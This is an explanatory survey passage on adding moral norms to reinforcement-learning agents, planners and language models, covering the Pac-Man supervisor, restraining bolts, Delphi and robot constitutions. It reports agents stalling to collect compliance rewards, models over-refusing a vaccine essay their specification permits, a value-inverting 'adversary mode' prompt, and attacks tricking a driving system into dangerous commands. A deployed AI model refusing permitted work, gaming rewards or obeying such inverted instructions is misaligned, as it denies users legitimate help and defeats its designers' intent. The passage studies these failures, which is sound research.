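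Suppose a care robot normally ranks a patient's privacy above informing the family, but reverses the two in an emergency. If the patient falls, the condition for an emergency becomes true and the robot calls the patient's daughter. The situation changed the ranking, which changed the verdict. The designer wrote both rankings in advance and can check them before anybody uses the robot.

Designers also have to check the guards. If a fall does not make the emergency guard true, the robot will apply the wrong ranking even though it follows its rules correctly. Ten independent guards that each switch one rule on or off produce up to 1,024 sets of rules, and an eleventh guard doubles that number. A designer who adds one rule that applies in every context has to check it against every set.

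Someone also has to decide which values must be respected in every context. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that asking the people affected for their values is not enough to guarantee a correct system, partly because some dilemmas have no agreed solution. They describe two broad categories of ethical property from their own work and call on other researchers to study more systematically what should have to be proved about a machine-ethics system.

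## Norms and moral values added to reinforcement-learning agents, 2018–2026

Winfield's robots simulate an action before taking it. A reinforcement-learning agent finds out by trial and error which actions pay. After each action the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s*. When it receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s′*, it corrects the estimate:

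*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*(*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*))

The learning rate *α* sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor *γ*, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. After enough training, the agent has a policy, which specifies what to do in each state.

Designers can add moral rules to an agent in two ways. They can use a supervisor that removes forbidden actions from the agent's options before it chooses, which takes effect immediately and doesn't change the learned policy. They can also change the reward so that the agent learns to follow the rules, which usually requires retraining.

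### Eight norm bases for Pac-Man

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues at TU Wien in Vienna built a supervisor and tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) described the first version, and *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022) reported much larger tests.

Pac-Man earns 10 points for each food pellet, loses 1 point per move and gains 500 for clearing the maze. Two ghosts wander at random and end the game if they catch it. After Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" for a while and it can eat them for 200 points each, but the group's main rule forbids eating them.

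The supervisor consults a norm base, a set of obligations, prohibitions and permissions written in a logic that allows exceptions and priorities. The norm "Do not eat ghosts" doesn't specify any moves, so further rules define which moves count as eating a ghost. Moving north counts if a scared ghost could end up in the cell to the north. At each step, a theorem prover works out which moves the norms forbid, and the policy picks the best remaining move. Arkin's governor instead vetoes an action after other software has chosen it.

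The group trained an agent on 250 games and tested it on 1,000 under each norm base. All the agents in the table had learned to hunt scared ghosts.

| Norm base | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Vegan: eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.020 |
| Vegetarian: eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 / 0.79 |
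| Vegetarian, and avoid risky places | 90.1% | 1,361 | 0 / 0.81 |
| Vegan, and avoid power pellets (cautious) | 13.9% | 28 | 0 / 0 |
| Vegan, and avoid the areas around them (over-cautious) | 0% | −175 | 0 / 0 |
| Vegan until the first violation, then anything goes | 91.4% | 1,232 | 0.048 / 0.049 |
| Vegan until the first violation, then ghosts of that colour allowed | 90.6% | 1,216 | 0.025 / 0.043 |

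The eighth norm base, which regulates how Pac-Man should eat a ghost if it has to, has no batch of games behind it.

The vegan rule lowered the agent's score by 398 points a game and hardly changed how often it won. By a hand calculation, the 1.7 ghosts a game it no longer ate account for about 339 of those points. A second agent, which had learned to avoid all ghosts, averaged 1,208 points without the rule and 1,217 with it. A rule's effect on the score therefore depends on what the agent was doing before.

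### Choosing the lesser violation

Pac-Man still ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games under the vegan rule, because it sometimes had no permitted move. Neufeld and colleagues proved that this can happen only when scared ghosts block both ways out of a corridor or corner, or when one ghost blocks the mouth of a dead end. Standing still also breaks the rule, because a ghost could walk into Pac-Man.

In these positions the supervisor scores each move. It temporarily assumes that the move is obligatory and counts what happens to the rules:

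score = rules applied − rules defeated

Every rule that forbids the move is defeated, and any rule that requires it applies. The supervisor passes the highest-scoring moves to the policy, which breaks ties by expected points. The group took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts between commands in the Vedas.

The formula counts rules without regard to how serious they are, so stating the same norms differently can change a verdict. Suppose one move would break a rule protecting the blue ghost and another would break a rule protecting the orange ghost, so the two moves tie. If a designer adds a second rule that protects the blue ghost in different words, the first move breaks two rules instead of one and the supervisor chooses the second move, even though the added rule forbids nothing new. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023)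 rebuilds the supervisor in another logic, using constraints that a solver may break for a penalty. A designer can make one violation count for more than another by giving it a larger penalty.

The group's eighth norm base adds a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only after another rule has been violated. It leaves the vegan rule against eating ghosts at full strength, but requires Pac-Man to stand still if it does eat one. The group tried this on one position from its logs, with a scared ghost directly to the east and another round a corner to the north-west. The supervisor then recommended only stopping, because going east or west would break two rules instead of one.

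### A harmless rule and a ruinous one

The supervisor logs every forced violation, and the group used the logs to write new rules. In an early batch of 100 games, the vegetarian agent ate one blue ghost when it and the ghost reached a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost was not yet scared when Pac-Man chose its move, so no rule applied. The group then added a rule that Pac-Man must keep away from power pellets when a ghost was near. In the next 100 games it ate no blue ghosts, but its win rate fell from 94% to 87%.

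Neither effect appeared in the larger test. Over 1,000 games, the vegetarian agent ate no blue ghosts with or without the extra rule, and it won slightly more often with the rule. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the difference to longer training, since the early agents had practised on only 100 games.

When the group applied the same kind of rule to power pellets, wins fell from 90.7% to 13.9%. This cautious norm base prevented all violations, since ghosts are never scared unless Pac-Man eats a power pellet. Pac-Man doesn't need the pellets to win, but wins fell partly because the rule created four more places where ghosts can trap it. The policy also had not learned the rule, so it kept choosing a move that the supervisor kept removing. Where the next best choice was to stop, Pac-Man stood still until something changed or a ghost ate it.

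The over-cautious version closed off whole areas that also contain food, so the agent could not win without breaking a norm. The agent could still satisfy each norm at every step, and a check for contradictions between the norms would have found none.

Permissions had a less certain effect. When the first violation lifted the ban entirely, the agent committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts in 1,000 games. When it lifted the ban for one colour only, the agent committed 57 violations and ate 68 ghosts. The group thinks that points from the permitted ghosts taught the agent to get into positions where it could not avoid eating one. This is plausible, and it would be a serious flaw in a real system. But the evidence is thin, because if violations are independent, two such batches will often differ by around 10 by chance, and the gap here is 12 to 14.

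### Why paying for obedience backfires

An agent that learned the rules during training might not get stuck as the cautious Pac-Man did. In Neufeld's *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), the supervisor punishes the agent during training whenever it breaks a norm. The agent treats avoiding violations and scoring points as separate objectives. The paper reports that the punishments worked whatever their size. But running a theorem prover throughout training is slow, and this version could not handle deadlines.

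The group then turned to the restraining bolt, a technique named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) imagine an authority that imposes requirements on somebody else's learning agent. The authority writes them as formulas about sequences of events, using its own description of the world, and the agent earns extra reward for satisfying them. A small state machine for each formula tracks what has happened so far, such as whether a merchant has visited the market since leaving home.

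Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that rewards for obedience can make an agent stall. Their merchant gathers wood and ore, crosses areas where bandits attack, and sells its goods at a market. Suppose it earns a reward *r* at every step on which it has not broken a ban on cutting wood. It has three options:

- obey the ban and sell only ore
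- cut the wood anyway and sell both
- stay among the bandits, failing to escape, and collect *r* for as long as possible

With a discount factor of 0.9, obeying earns more than cutting wood only if *r* is above 103.1, and more than stalling only if *r* is below 60.0, so no reward satisfies both conditions. By a hand calculation from the same formulas, a discount factor of 0.8 would allow any reward between about 76 and 123, but a designer may already have chosen the factor to suit the agent's main task.

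The group solved this by penalizing violations and giving no reward for compliance. In the same hand-worked example, any penalty above 103.1 makes obeying the best of the three options, because the agent no longer gets a reward for standing still.

A permission cancels a penalty. The merchant loses 100 points for cutting wood, and a permission to cut it when carrying none returns those 100 points. In the test, the merchant cut wood exactly once. The penalty and the number of points returned have to match. If a designer returned 110 points, the agent would gain 10 by using its permission, and the permission would start to work like a request. If the designer returned only 90, the agent might never use the permission.

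For a norm about bandits, the group penalized the merchant 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods once attacked. When the map forced the merchant through one such area, it gave up its goods, then avoided the next area even though the route through it had more resources. It avoided the second area only because the state machine resets after each violation. Without the reset, entering that area would have brought no further penalty.

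### Turning a ranking into penalties

Penalties are harder to choose by trial and error when norms conflict. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) presents a method for calculating the smallest penalties that will enforce a given priority order among norms.

The group proved that an acceptable policy always exists when the norms are ranked. The agent keeps only the policies that are best for the top norm, then the best of those for the next, and so on, with its own goal last, and each step leaves at least one policy. Without a ranking, there may be no policy that minimises violations of every norm at once.

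When the merchant's only norm was a ban on entering dangerous areas, it circled near its home until time ran out, because every road to the market begins with a dangerous area. The designers then added a higher-ranked norm requiring it to reach the market before sunset. With both norms, the merchant crossed the first dangerous area, still avoided the second and arrived in time.

The penalties were 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the lower-ranked norm carries the larger penalty. This is probably because the merchant already earns money at the market, so a small penalty is enough to make it go there, while a larger one is needed to keep it away from the resources in the second dangerous area.

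Because the agent stores separate estimates for each norm, a designer can suspend one by setting its weight to zero, then restore it later without repeating the most demanding calculation. In one test, a permission to cut wood came into force after 15 steps, and the merchant passed the first tree and cut the second. The stored estimates predict what will happen if the agent keeps behaving as it did in training, so after a norm is lifted they may still reflect habits the norm produced. The test was too simple to reveal this limit. A designer also cannot switch on a norm that the agent has never trained on, because it has no stored estimates. The calculation also takes considerable time and memory, about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes to find the two penalties in the sunset example.

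### Conflicting norms in a larger game

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) replaced the stored tables with neural networks and returned to Pac-Man, in a smaller maze. They added a "hungry" norm that requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, and gave it priority over the vegan rule, which it contradicts.

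They trained new agents for each norm base, using two standard methods: deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate Q-values, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. The table gives the PPO results, averaged over 20 agents that each played 10,000 games. Training length varied between rows.

| Norm base | Games that broke the hungry norm | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
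|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Vegetarian (blue ghosts allowed) | – | 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
| Hungry | 5.6% | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | 3.6% | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry and vegetarian | 4.8% | 0.40 | 86% | 1,194 |
| Hungry and vegan, and lose a turn after eating a ghost | 3.3% | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

The agent handled the direct conflict well, eating barely more than the one ghost that the higher norm requires. Permission to eat blue ghosts removes the conflict, because eating one satisfies the hungry norm without violating any other. Yet the agent under both norms ate 0.40 orange ghosts a game, about 17 times as many as the agent under the vegetarian norm alone. Adding an obligation can thus increase violations of an older rule even when the agent could obey both.

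The choice of penalties probably explains some of this. With DQN, the same addition raised the number of orange ghosts eaten from 0.05 to 0.21, and a different set of penalties brought it back to 0.05. The learning method also matters. Under the vegetarian norm base, DQN agents ate 1.9 blue ghosts a game, roughly as many as agents with no norms, while PPO agents ate 0.7. The group suspects that PPO had trouble telling the ghosts apart and so treated some of what was now permitted as still banned.

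Strict rankings also caused a problem that the merchant's small world had hidden. If avoiding collisions comes first and every journey carries some risk of one, a self-driving car must stay in the garage. Neufeld and colleagues therefore weakened the ranking. They tried many penalties and chose those that maximised this total:

score ÷ highest possible score + Σ *b*^*w* × compliance

Here *w* is a norm's rank, and compliance is 1 if the agent never breaks the norm. The number *b* controls how strict the ranking is, and the group used 10. For the hungry and vegetarian norms, assuming at most two orange ghosts a game, we calculate that one more failure of the hungry norm in 100 games is acceptable under the formula at *b* = 10 if it saves more than 20 orange ghosts. At *b* = 61, it would have to save more than 122. The group found that raising *b* slightly improved compliance with the hungry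 norm but led to many more orange ghosts being eaten.

The trained agents broke the vegan rule less often than the supervised agent of 2022, in a maze where ghosts are harder to avoid. They also mostly outperformed two rival methods that plan around violations. But adding a norm to a supervised agent takes one new rule, while adding one to the trained agents can take a search of 100 trials with five agents each. At about five hours per agent for the longest training runs, that search would take about 2,500 hours on a single processor core, by hand calculation. Only then can anyone see how the new norm affects the old ones.

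The agents also depend on accurate labels, such as which ghost is blue. When the group trained agents on pictures of the game, the agents learned to follow the vegan, vegetarian and hungry norms separately but not in conflicting combinations.

### Values that change while agents share energy

Unlike the single Pac-Man, Chaput and colleagues' energy-sharing agents affect one another, because each represents a household that draws on a common supply. In *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023), the households can use power from a local hydroelectric plant or trade with a national grid that pollutes more. Each action consists of six numbers that set amounts such as how much energy to consume or buy. The agents see some shared information, but their personal data stays private.

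The rewards measure moral considerations such as the household's comfort, equal comfort across households, and not consuming too much. Each reward can cover one or several considerations. Designers can therefore add or remove a consideration while the agents continue to learn.

An invented example, calculated by hand, shows how such a change could work if the reward is the average of the active values.

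| Action | Comfort | Equality | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a lot | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Use a little | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

When the reward counts only comfort, the household uses a lot. It still does when equality is added, because using a lot averages 0.60 and using less averages 0.55. Adding restraint changes these averages to 0.47 and 0.63, so the household uses less and its comfort score drops from 0.9 to 0.4. Each added value also reduces the weight of the others. Comfort goes from all of the reward to a third of it, although nobody decided that it had become less important.

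An agent that starts using less when restraint is added may continue to do so after restraint is removed. Suppose the agent always takes the action with the higher estimated reward and corrects that estimate by a tenth of the error after each attempt. Once the designer adds restraint, using a lot earns less than the agent expects, and after five attempts it switches to using a little. If the designer then removes restraint, using a lot becomes the better choice again, but the agent never switches back. It no longer tries using a lot, so its estimate for that action stays at about 0.545, just below the 0.55 it now gets for using a little.

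Real learning agents avoid this trap by sometimes trying actions that look worse. But they also do this while restraint is active, and over a long period those trials would lower the estimate for using a lot to about 0.47. If this agent used a lot at random in 5% of its decisions, it would then need about ten such trials, or 200 decisions, to recover after restraint was removed. An agent detects a change in its values only through the rewards for the actions it takes, so a removed value can keep affecting its behaviour for much longer than an added value takes to have an effect.

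### Planning under an ethical constraint

If the designer already knows the possible states, the effects of each action and the rewards, a planner can calculate the best policy without learning. Computer scientists call such a description a Markov decision process, which *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (2023) presents as the basic model for decisions whose effects unfold over time.

Justin Svegliato, Samer Nashed and Shlomo Zilberstein took this route in *Ethically compliant sequential decision making* (2021). In their planners, an ethical theory constrains the policy. The program looks for the policy *π* with the highest task value *V* among those the theory allows:

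maximise *V*(*π*), subject to *π* satisfying the ethical constraint

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) cites this work alongside a 2024 proposal by Stojanovski and colleagues to use moral worth as the reward. A large enough task reward can outweigh a moral norm added as a penalty, but not one added as a constraint.

The planner may lose task value by satisfying the constraint. Adding a duty or a forbidden state can only remove policies from the list, so this loss never falls. How much it rises depends on what the designer has already ruled out. In an invented example, a delivery car has three routes: the city centre, worth 100; a motorway, worth 85; and an unlit country lane, worth 70. The table for this example was worked out by hand.

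| Forbidden states | Best remaining route | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | City centre | 0 |
| Motorways | City centre | 0 |
| Crowded streets | Motorway | 15 |
| Crowded streets and motorways | Country lane | 30 |
| Crowded streets, motorways and unlit roads | None | – |

Forbidding motorways causes no loss by itself, but it causes a loss of 15 when crowded streets are already forbidden. A designer who measured each ban separately would find losses of 0 for motorways and 15 for crowded streets, and would expect a total of 15 when the actual total is 30.

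In the last row, each ban is reasonable and none contradicts another, but together they rule out every road, leaving no acceptable policy. Duties can also rule out every route. Suppose a planner allows a total of 3 points of neglect across all duties, and taking the country lane neglects punctuality by 2. If the designer adds a duty to save fuel, which taking the lane also neglects by 2, the total is 4 and the last acceptable route is ruled out. The designer then has to drop a duty or raise the limit, and raising it may readmit routes that the older duties had excluded.

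If a planner is allowed to leave the car parked, it can always return that policy, which has a task value of 0. Whether this is an acceptable solution depends on what the parcel contains, but the planner accounts for the contents only if someone has also defined late delivery as a moral matter.

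## Written rules and example judgments given to language models, 2021–2026

Neufeld's supervisor needed every norm written in a formal logic, with extra rules to define which moves count as eating a ghost. A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, can take a norm written as an ordinary sentence. Designers can give it moral guidance by training it further on example judgments, much as the Andersons trained GenEth on cases, or by writing rules into its prompt, the text it receives with each question.

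### From four cases to 1.7 million

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) built Delphi, which judges everyday situations described in a phrase or sentence. They trained Unicorn, a language model that could already answer commonsense questions, on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments, which they called the Commonsense Norm Bank. Delphi answers yes or no, or gives a short verdict such as "it's rude".

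The revised Delphi preprint reports that the model gave the right judgment for 92.8% of examples it had not seen, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model at the time. The two models differed in more than their moral training, so the gap can't be attributed to that training alone. Testing Delphi against Unicorn, the model it was trained from, on the same questions would better isolate the effect of the added judgments.

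The test examples also came from the Norm Bank, so the score measures agreement with the kind of people who supplied the training judgments. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the project, argues that it is unreasonable to expect such a model to do more than mimic that population.

Delphi's verdicts can change when a few words are added to a description. It rates skipping work as wrong, but as okay when you are sick and bad when you pretend to be sick. It rates skipping work because you feel lazy as wrong, but skipping optional work for the same reason as okay. As with the antibiotic patient's false rumour, these additions change the situation, while Delphi's training stays the same. Delphi does less well with acts that may be illegal. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports the team's example that being in a hurry should never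 excuse running a red light.

Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports Delphi's verdicts on spending different amounts on Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi labeled $15 reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. The verdict must change somewhere between $15 million and $15 billion, but the only way to find that threshold is to ask Delphi about more amounts, whereas a reader could look up such a threshold in MedEthEx's clauses.

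### Corrections after the launch

The public sent Delphi more than four million queries. Visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, according to Carnegie Council. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and shortly afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes before asking anything, but neither addition changed the verdicts.

The team later moved the website to an improved version, Delphi+. Researchers have to ask both versions the same questions to find out what such an update changes. As in Guarini's network, training that corrects some answers may disturb others, and Delphi's larger training set makes the effect of each case much harder to trace. A thousand new judgments would make up less than 0.06% of the Norm Bank, but that share doesn't show how many answers they would change.

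The other possible correction is to add explicit constraints. Jiang and colleagues base their plan on Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which principles can also correct judgments, but Delphi supplies only the judgments. In a model trained only on judgments, a rule such as one that nobody may be treated worse because of race has no special standing, and the model's verdicts can break it if enough of the training examples do.

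Jiang, Hwang and colleagues write in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) that millions of people already rely on chatbots and other AI systems to help them make decisions.

### Edits of a few words

A classifier that is accurate on ordinary test cases may still misjudge slightly different ones. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) tested this with contrast sets, which apply the idea of Guarini's contrast cases to a whole test set.

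The stories came from Moral Stories, one of the sources of the Norm Bank. Each story has a social norm, a situation, an intention, an action and a consequence. Moral Stories had already measured how adding a rule affects a classifier that labels the action moral or immoral. The classifier was right 84% of the time when it read only the action, 92% when it also read the norm, and 99% when it read the action, norm, situation and consequence. Fitzgerald puts the accuracy of the paper's best model at 99.8%.

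Fitzgerald used a replica that scored 99.55% on the original 2,000 test stories, then edited stories from the first 333 rows of the dataset in four ways.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Edited stories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap names or genders | No | 324 | 100% |
| Replace the norm with an irrelevant or misleading one | No | 333 | 98.2% |
| Add wording that suggests a verdict | No | 328 | 71.7% |
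| Change a detail that reverses the right answer | Yes | 188 | 51.6% |

The edits in the last row could be as short as three to five words. In one story, a child gives her classmates cigarettes, and the edit turns them into candy cigarettes. The classifier had been right about nearly all the original stories, and every edit reversed the right answer. Its 51.6% accuracy therefore means, by hand calculation, that it changed its verdict in about 97 of the 188 stories and kept the old one in about 91. It did worst when the edit changed an object, as with the cigarettes, and got only 6 of those 23 right.

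The third row shows the opposite error. Saying that Sam "behaves morally" by shooting the man who took his parking space doesn't change what Sam did, but wording of this kind reversed many verdicts. This error can't occur in MedEthEx's clauses, which take only numbers as input, although the person who assigns the numbers might make it.

The second row, the most relevant to steering a model with rules, shows that replacing a norm with a misleading one, or even reversing it, changed almost nothing. Fitzgerald suggests that norms matter more while a model is learning than when it gives a verdict. Alternatively, the consequences, which the classifier also read, may have been enough to settle most stories. Repeating the test with a classifier that reads only the action and the norm would help to decide between these explanations, since that classifier gained eight percentage points from having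 the norm.

One person wrote the edits and decided the new labels, and some of the groups are very small. But a few disputed labels could not explain the drop from 99.55% to 51.6%. Fitzgerald expects training on more edited stories to help, as altered copies of cases did for METHAD.

### A constitution for robots

Asimov's laws were once a standard example of rules that nobody could program, because they are in English. Vanderelst and Winfield avoided this problem by turning the laws into a formula. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, put the English text in the prompt. They call such a set of written rules a constitution. A model reads the constitution, a scene and a proposed instruction, then answers whether the instruction violates the constitution.

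Most of the constitutions were written by language models, starting from pictures of dangerous situations:

1. The team took an ordinary photograph of a home or office, and a model proposed a dangerous change to it, such as adding a chainsaw to a table.
2. An image generator made the change.
3. The model invented contexts for the new picture, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each.
4. It wrote rules that would prevent the bad instructions, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.

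The team could combine thousands of rules into a constitution by choosing some at random, having a model summarise them by theme, or going through the list and adding a rule only if it was not already covered and did not conflict with the others. The last method, called auto-merging, resembles the checks GenEth makes when an ethicist enters a case, except that it uses a language model to determine what counts as a conflict.

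In a second process, a model amends the rules by generating a situation in which a rule gives a bad result and writing an amendment to fix it. It repeats this until it finds no more problems or reaches a set number of rounds. For example, Asimov's First Law, read strictly, would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because an incision injures the patient, so the amendment requires the robot to minimise harm instead. In GenEth, by contrast, an ethicist supplies the problem cases and their verdicts.

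### Scores with and without rules

The test set, the ASIMOV Benchmark, contains questions about pictures, questions based on injury reports from American hospitals, and dilemmas, including some from science fiction. People labelled 1,140 of the instructions as desirable or undesirable, and the score is the percentage of labels that the model matches.

The team also ran each test in an adversary mode, instructing the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but to follow its constitution strictly. This mode is meant to separate the effect of the rules from that of the model's default moral judgments. The table gives selected results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model.

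| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversary mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| One line headed "You Decide" | 76.1% | 29.9% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Nine principles from Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% |
| The same nine, amended ten times | 87.9% | 74.0% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| The same 32, amended ten times | 85.7% | 76.9% |
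| 128 generated rules | 85.6% | 63.4% |
| The same 128, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two numbers in the last row. In normal mode, which is closer to how people would use such a robot, the best generated set scores about 4 points higher than no constitution and less than 3 points higher than Asimov's laws. The 32 unamended rules scored lower than no constitution.

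Even these small differences should be read with caution. When there was no constitution to violate, the team asked the model a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. "You Decide" is a fairer baseline in one respect, because the model got the same question as with the real constitutions. The gain over that baseline is nearly 12 points. The generated rules may also have had an advantage, because about 69% of the human labels, by hand calculation, are for pictures produced by the same process as the rules, although the pictures themselves were different. The team also compared 339 constitutions, so the highest score is probably partly due to luck.

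The benefit is clearer in the adversary results, where long, specific constitutions held up better. A rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" keeps its meaning when a model's values are reversed, but a short instruction to be good does not. The best constitution has almost 300,000 characters, however, and few people would read it all before approving it. A set of 32 rules generated from science fiction and amended twice, with about 12,500 characters, came within 2 points of that constitution's average score.

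### Amendments that help and amendments that hurt

Amending improved the generated rules and Anthropic's principles but made Asimov's laws worse in both modes. In normal mode, the score for the 128 generated rules fell from 85.6% to 80.6% after the first round of amendments, then rose to 86.2% after five rounds and 87.7% after ten.

Removing overlaps and conflicts between rules didn't reliably help either. Before any amendments, 128 randomly picked rules scored 86.4% in normal mode and 69.4% in adversary mode, higher than the 128 auto-merged rules in both modes.

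A smaller test used seven situations in which an attacker had tricked a self-driving system into producing a dangerous command, such as driving into a pedestrian. A second model, with its own constitution, had to catch the command. It caught five of the seven with a four-law version of Asimov's rules, and all seven after five rounds of amendments. With a set of 12 generated rules, its score fell from seven to five after ten rounds. It also caught all seven with no constitution when the prompt told it to reason step by step and to assume that the situation was real. All seven commands were dangerous, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score.

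The effect of a constitution may also depend on the model. On the injury questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 89.7% without rules and 87.6% with Asimov's laws, while the score of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, rose from 90.6% to 92.0% with the same laws. These questions had only 163 human labels, so each change amounts to about two to four answers, and the opposite directions could be due to chance. Arkin's governor would not vary in this way, because its formula gives the same result on any computer.

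In a live demonstration, the model correctly applied the rule "I should avoid harming living things" when someone proposed using a knife on a hand, but it also applied the rule to an egg. Sermanet and colleagues hesitate to call this an error, because people disagree about eating animals. They do say the model failed when it applied a rule about fragile items and didn't approve cutting a banana. They recommend that people review and edit generated constitutions for each workplace. One generated rule forbade touching door handles without adult supervision, which might suit a hospital but would prevent most robots from leaving a room.

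### Conflicts in a published specification

Companies that build chatbots write documents, called constitutions or model specifications, that describe how the chatbots should behave. These documents are usually used in training, so editing one doesn't change an existing model until the company retrains it or puts the new text in its prompt.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts in the written rules given to language models. They took pairs of values from a list of 3,307, such as following a user's instructions and serving the interests of a business, and had language models write requests that set the two against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The team put more than 300,000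 of these requests to 12 models and rated how strongly each answer favoured either value on a scale from 0 to 6. The models' answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

The team then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, using three other language models as judges. All five models broke the specification on 0.7% of the requests where their answers were similar and on 9.7% of those where their answers differed most. When all five break it on the same request, the specification itself may be flawed.

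Some of these failures came from conflicting principles. The specification tells a model to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid giving dangerous information. If a request could come from a researcher or from someone planning harm, refusing breaks the first principle and answering breaks the second. The two absolute bans in the earlier medical example conflict in the same way, but a chatbot answers anyway, and the user may never know of the conflict.

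According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), when principles clash or leave a gap, the training algorithm and the people who rate answers during training determine which answer is better. The priority order is then spread over many separate ratings.

The judges' disagreements make any count of these problems imprecise. Each pair of judges agreed on roughly 70% of answers. One request was for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge approved the answer because everything in it was true, and another rejected it because leaving out established science is not factual. The 9.7% rises to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough, instead of a majority's.

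Looking for disagreement between models also misses some conflicts in the specification. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification says they should present any point of view when asked. Zhang and colleagues found this case among requests on which the models behaved alike. Their method locates passages that need revision, but to learn whether a revision works, someone would have to train or prompt a model with the new text and repeat the requests.

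### Predicting what one more rule will do

With Arkin's formula, a reader can predict which way an added prohibition may change a verdict. Checking an instruction against a robot's constitution looks similar, since the model must decide whether the instruction violates any rule. A perfectly literal reader given one more rule could find more violations but not fewer.

Adding a rule to a language model's instructions can change how the model interprets the rules already there. Suppose a kitchen robot controlled by a language model refuses to crack eggs because of a rule about living things, and its owner adds "I should help with cooking". Taken literally, the new rule permits nothing that the old one forbids, but the model may still infer that eggs are ingredients and start cracking them. The owner wanted that change, but the same sentence might also make the model less careful about a child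 standing near the stove.

As with the agreement tests, a total score can hide such effects. When the score for Asimov's laws fell from 85.1% to 81.5%, the model made about 41 more mistakes on the 1,140 labelled instructions (calculated by hand, counting every label equally), but many more of its answers may have changed. One round of amendments can also change many rules, so the fall can't be traced to any one change.

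To measure the effect of one rule, an experimenter would run two prompts, identical except for that rule, several times on the same instructions and list every verdict that changed in either direction. The same procedure can measure the effect of moving a rule up or down the list. For a constitution of 128 rules, removing each in turn would take 145,920 judgments on the labelled instructions, even with one run per prompt. Removing every pair, to find rules that matter only in combination, would take about 9.3 million, and the experimenter would have to repeat all of these judgments for each new model.
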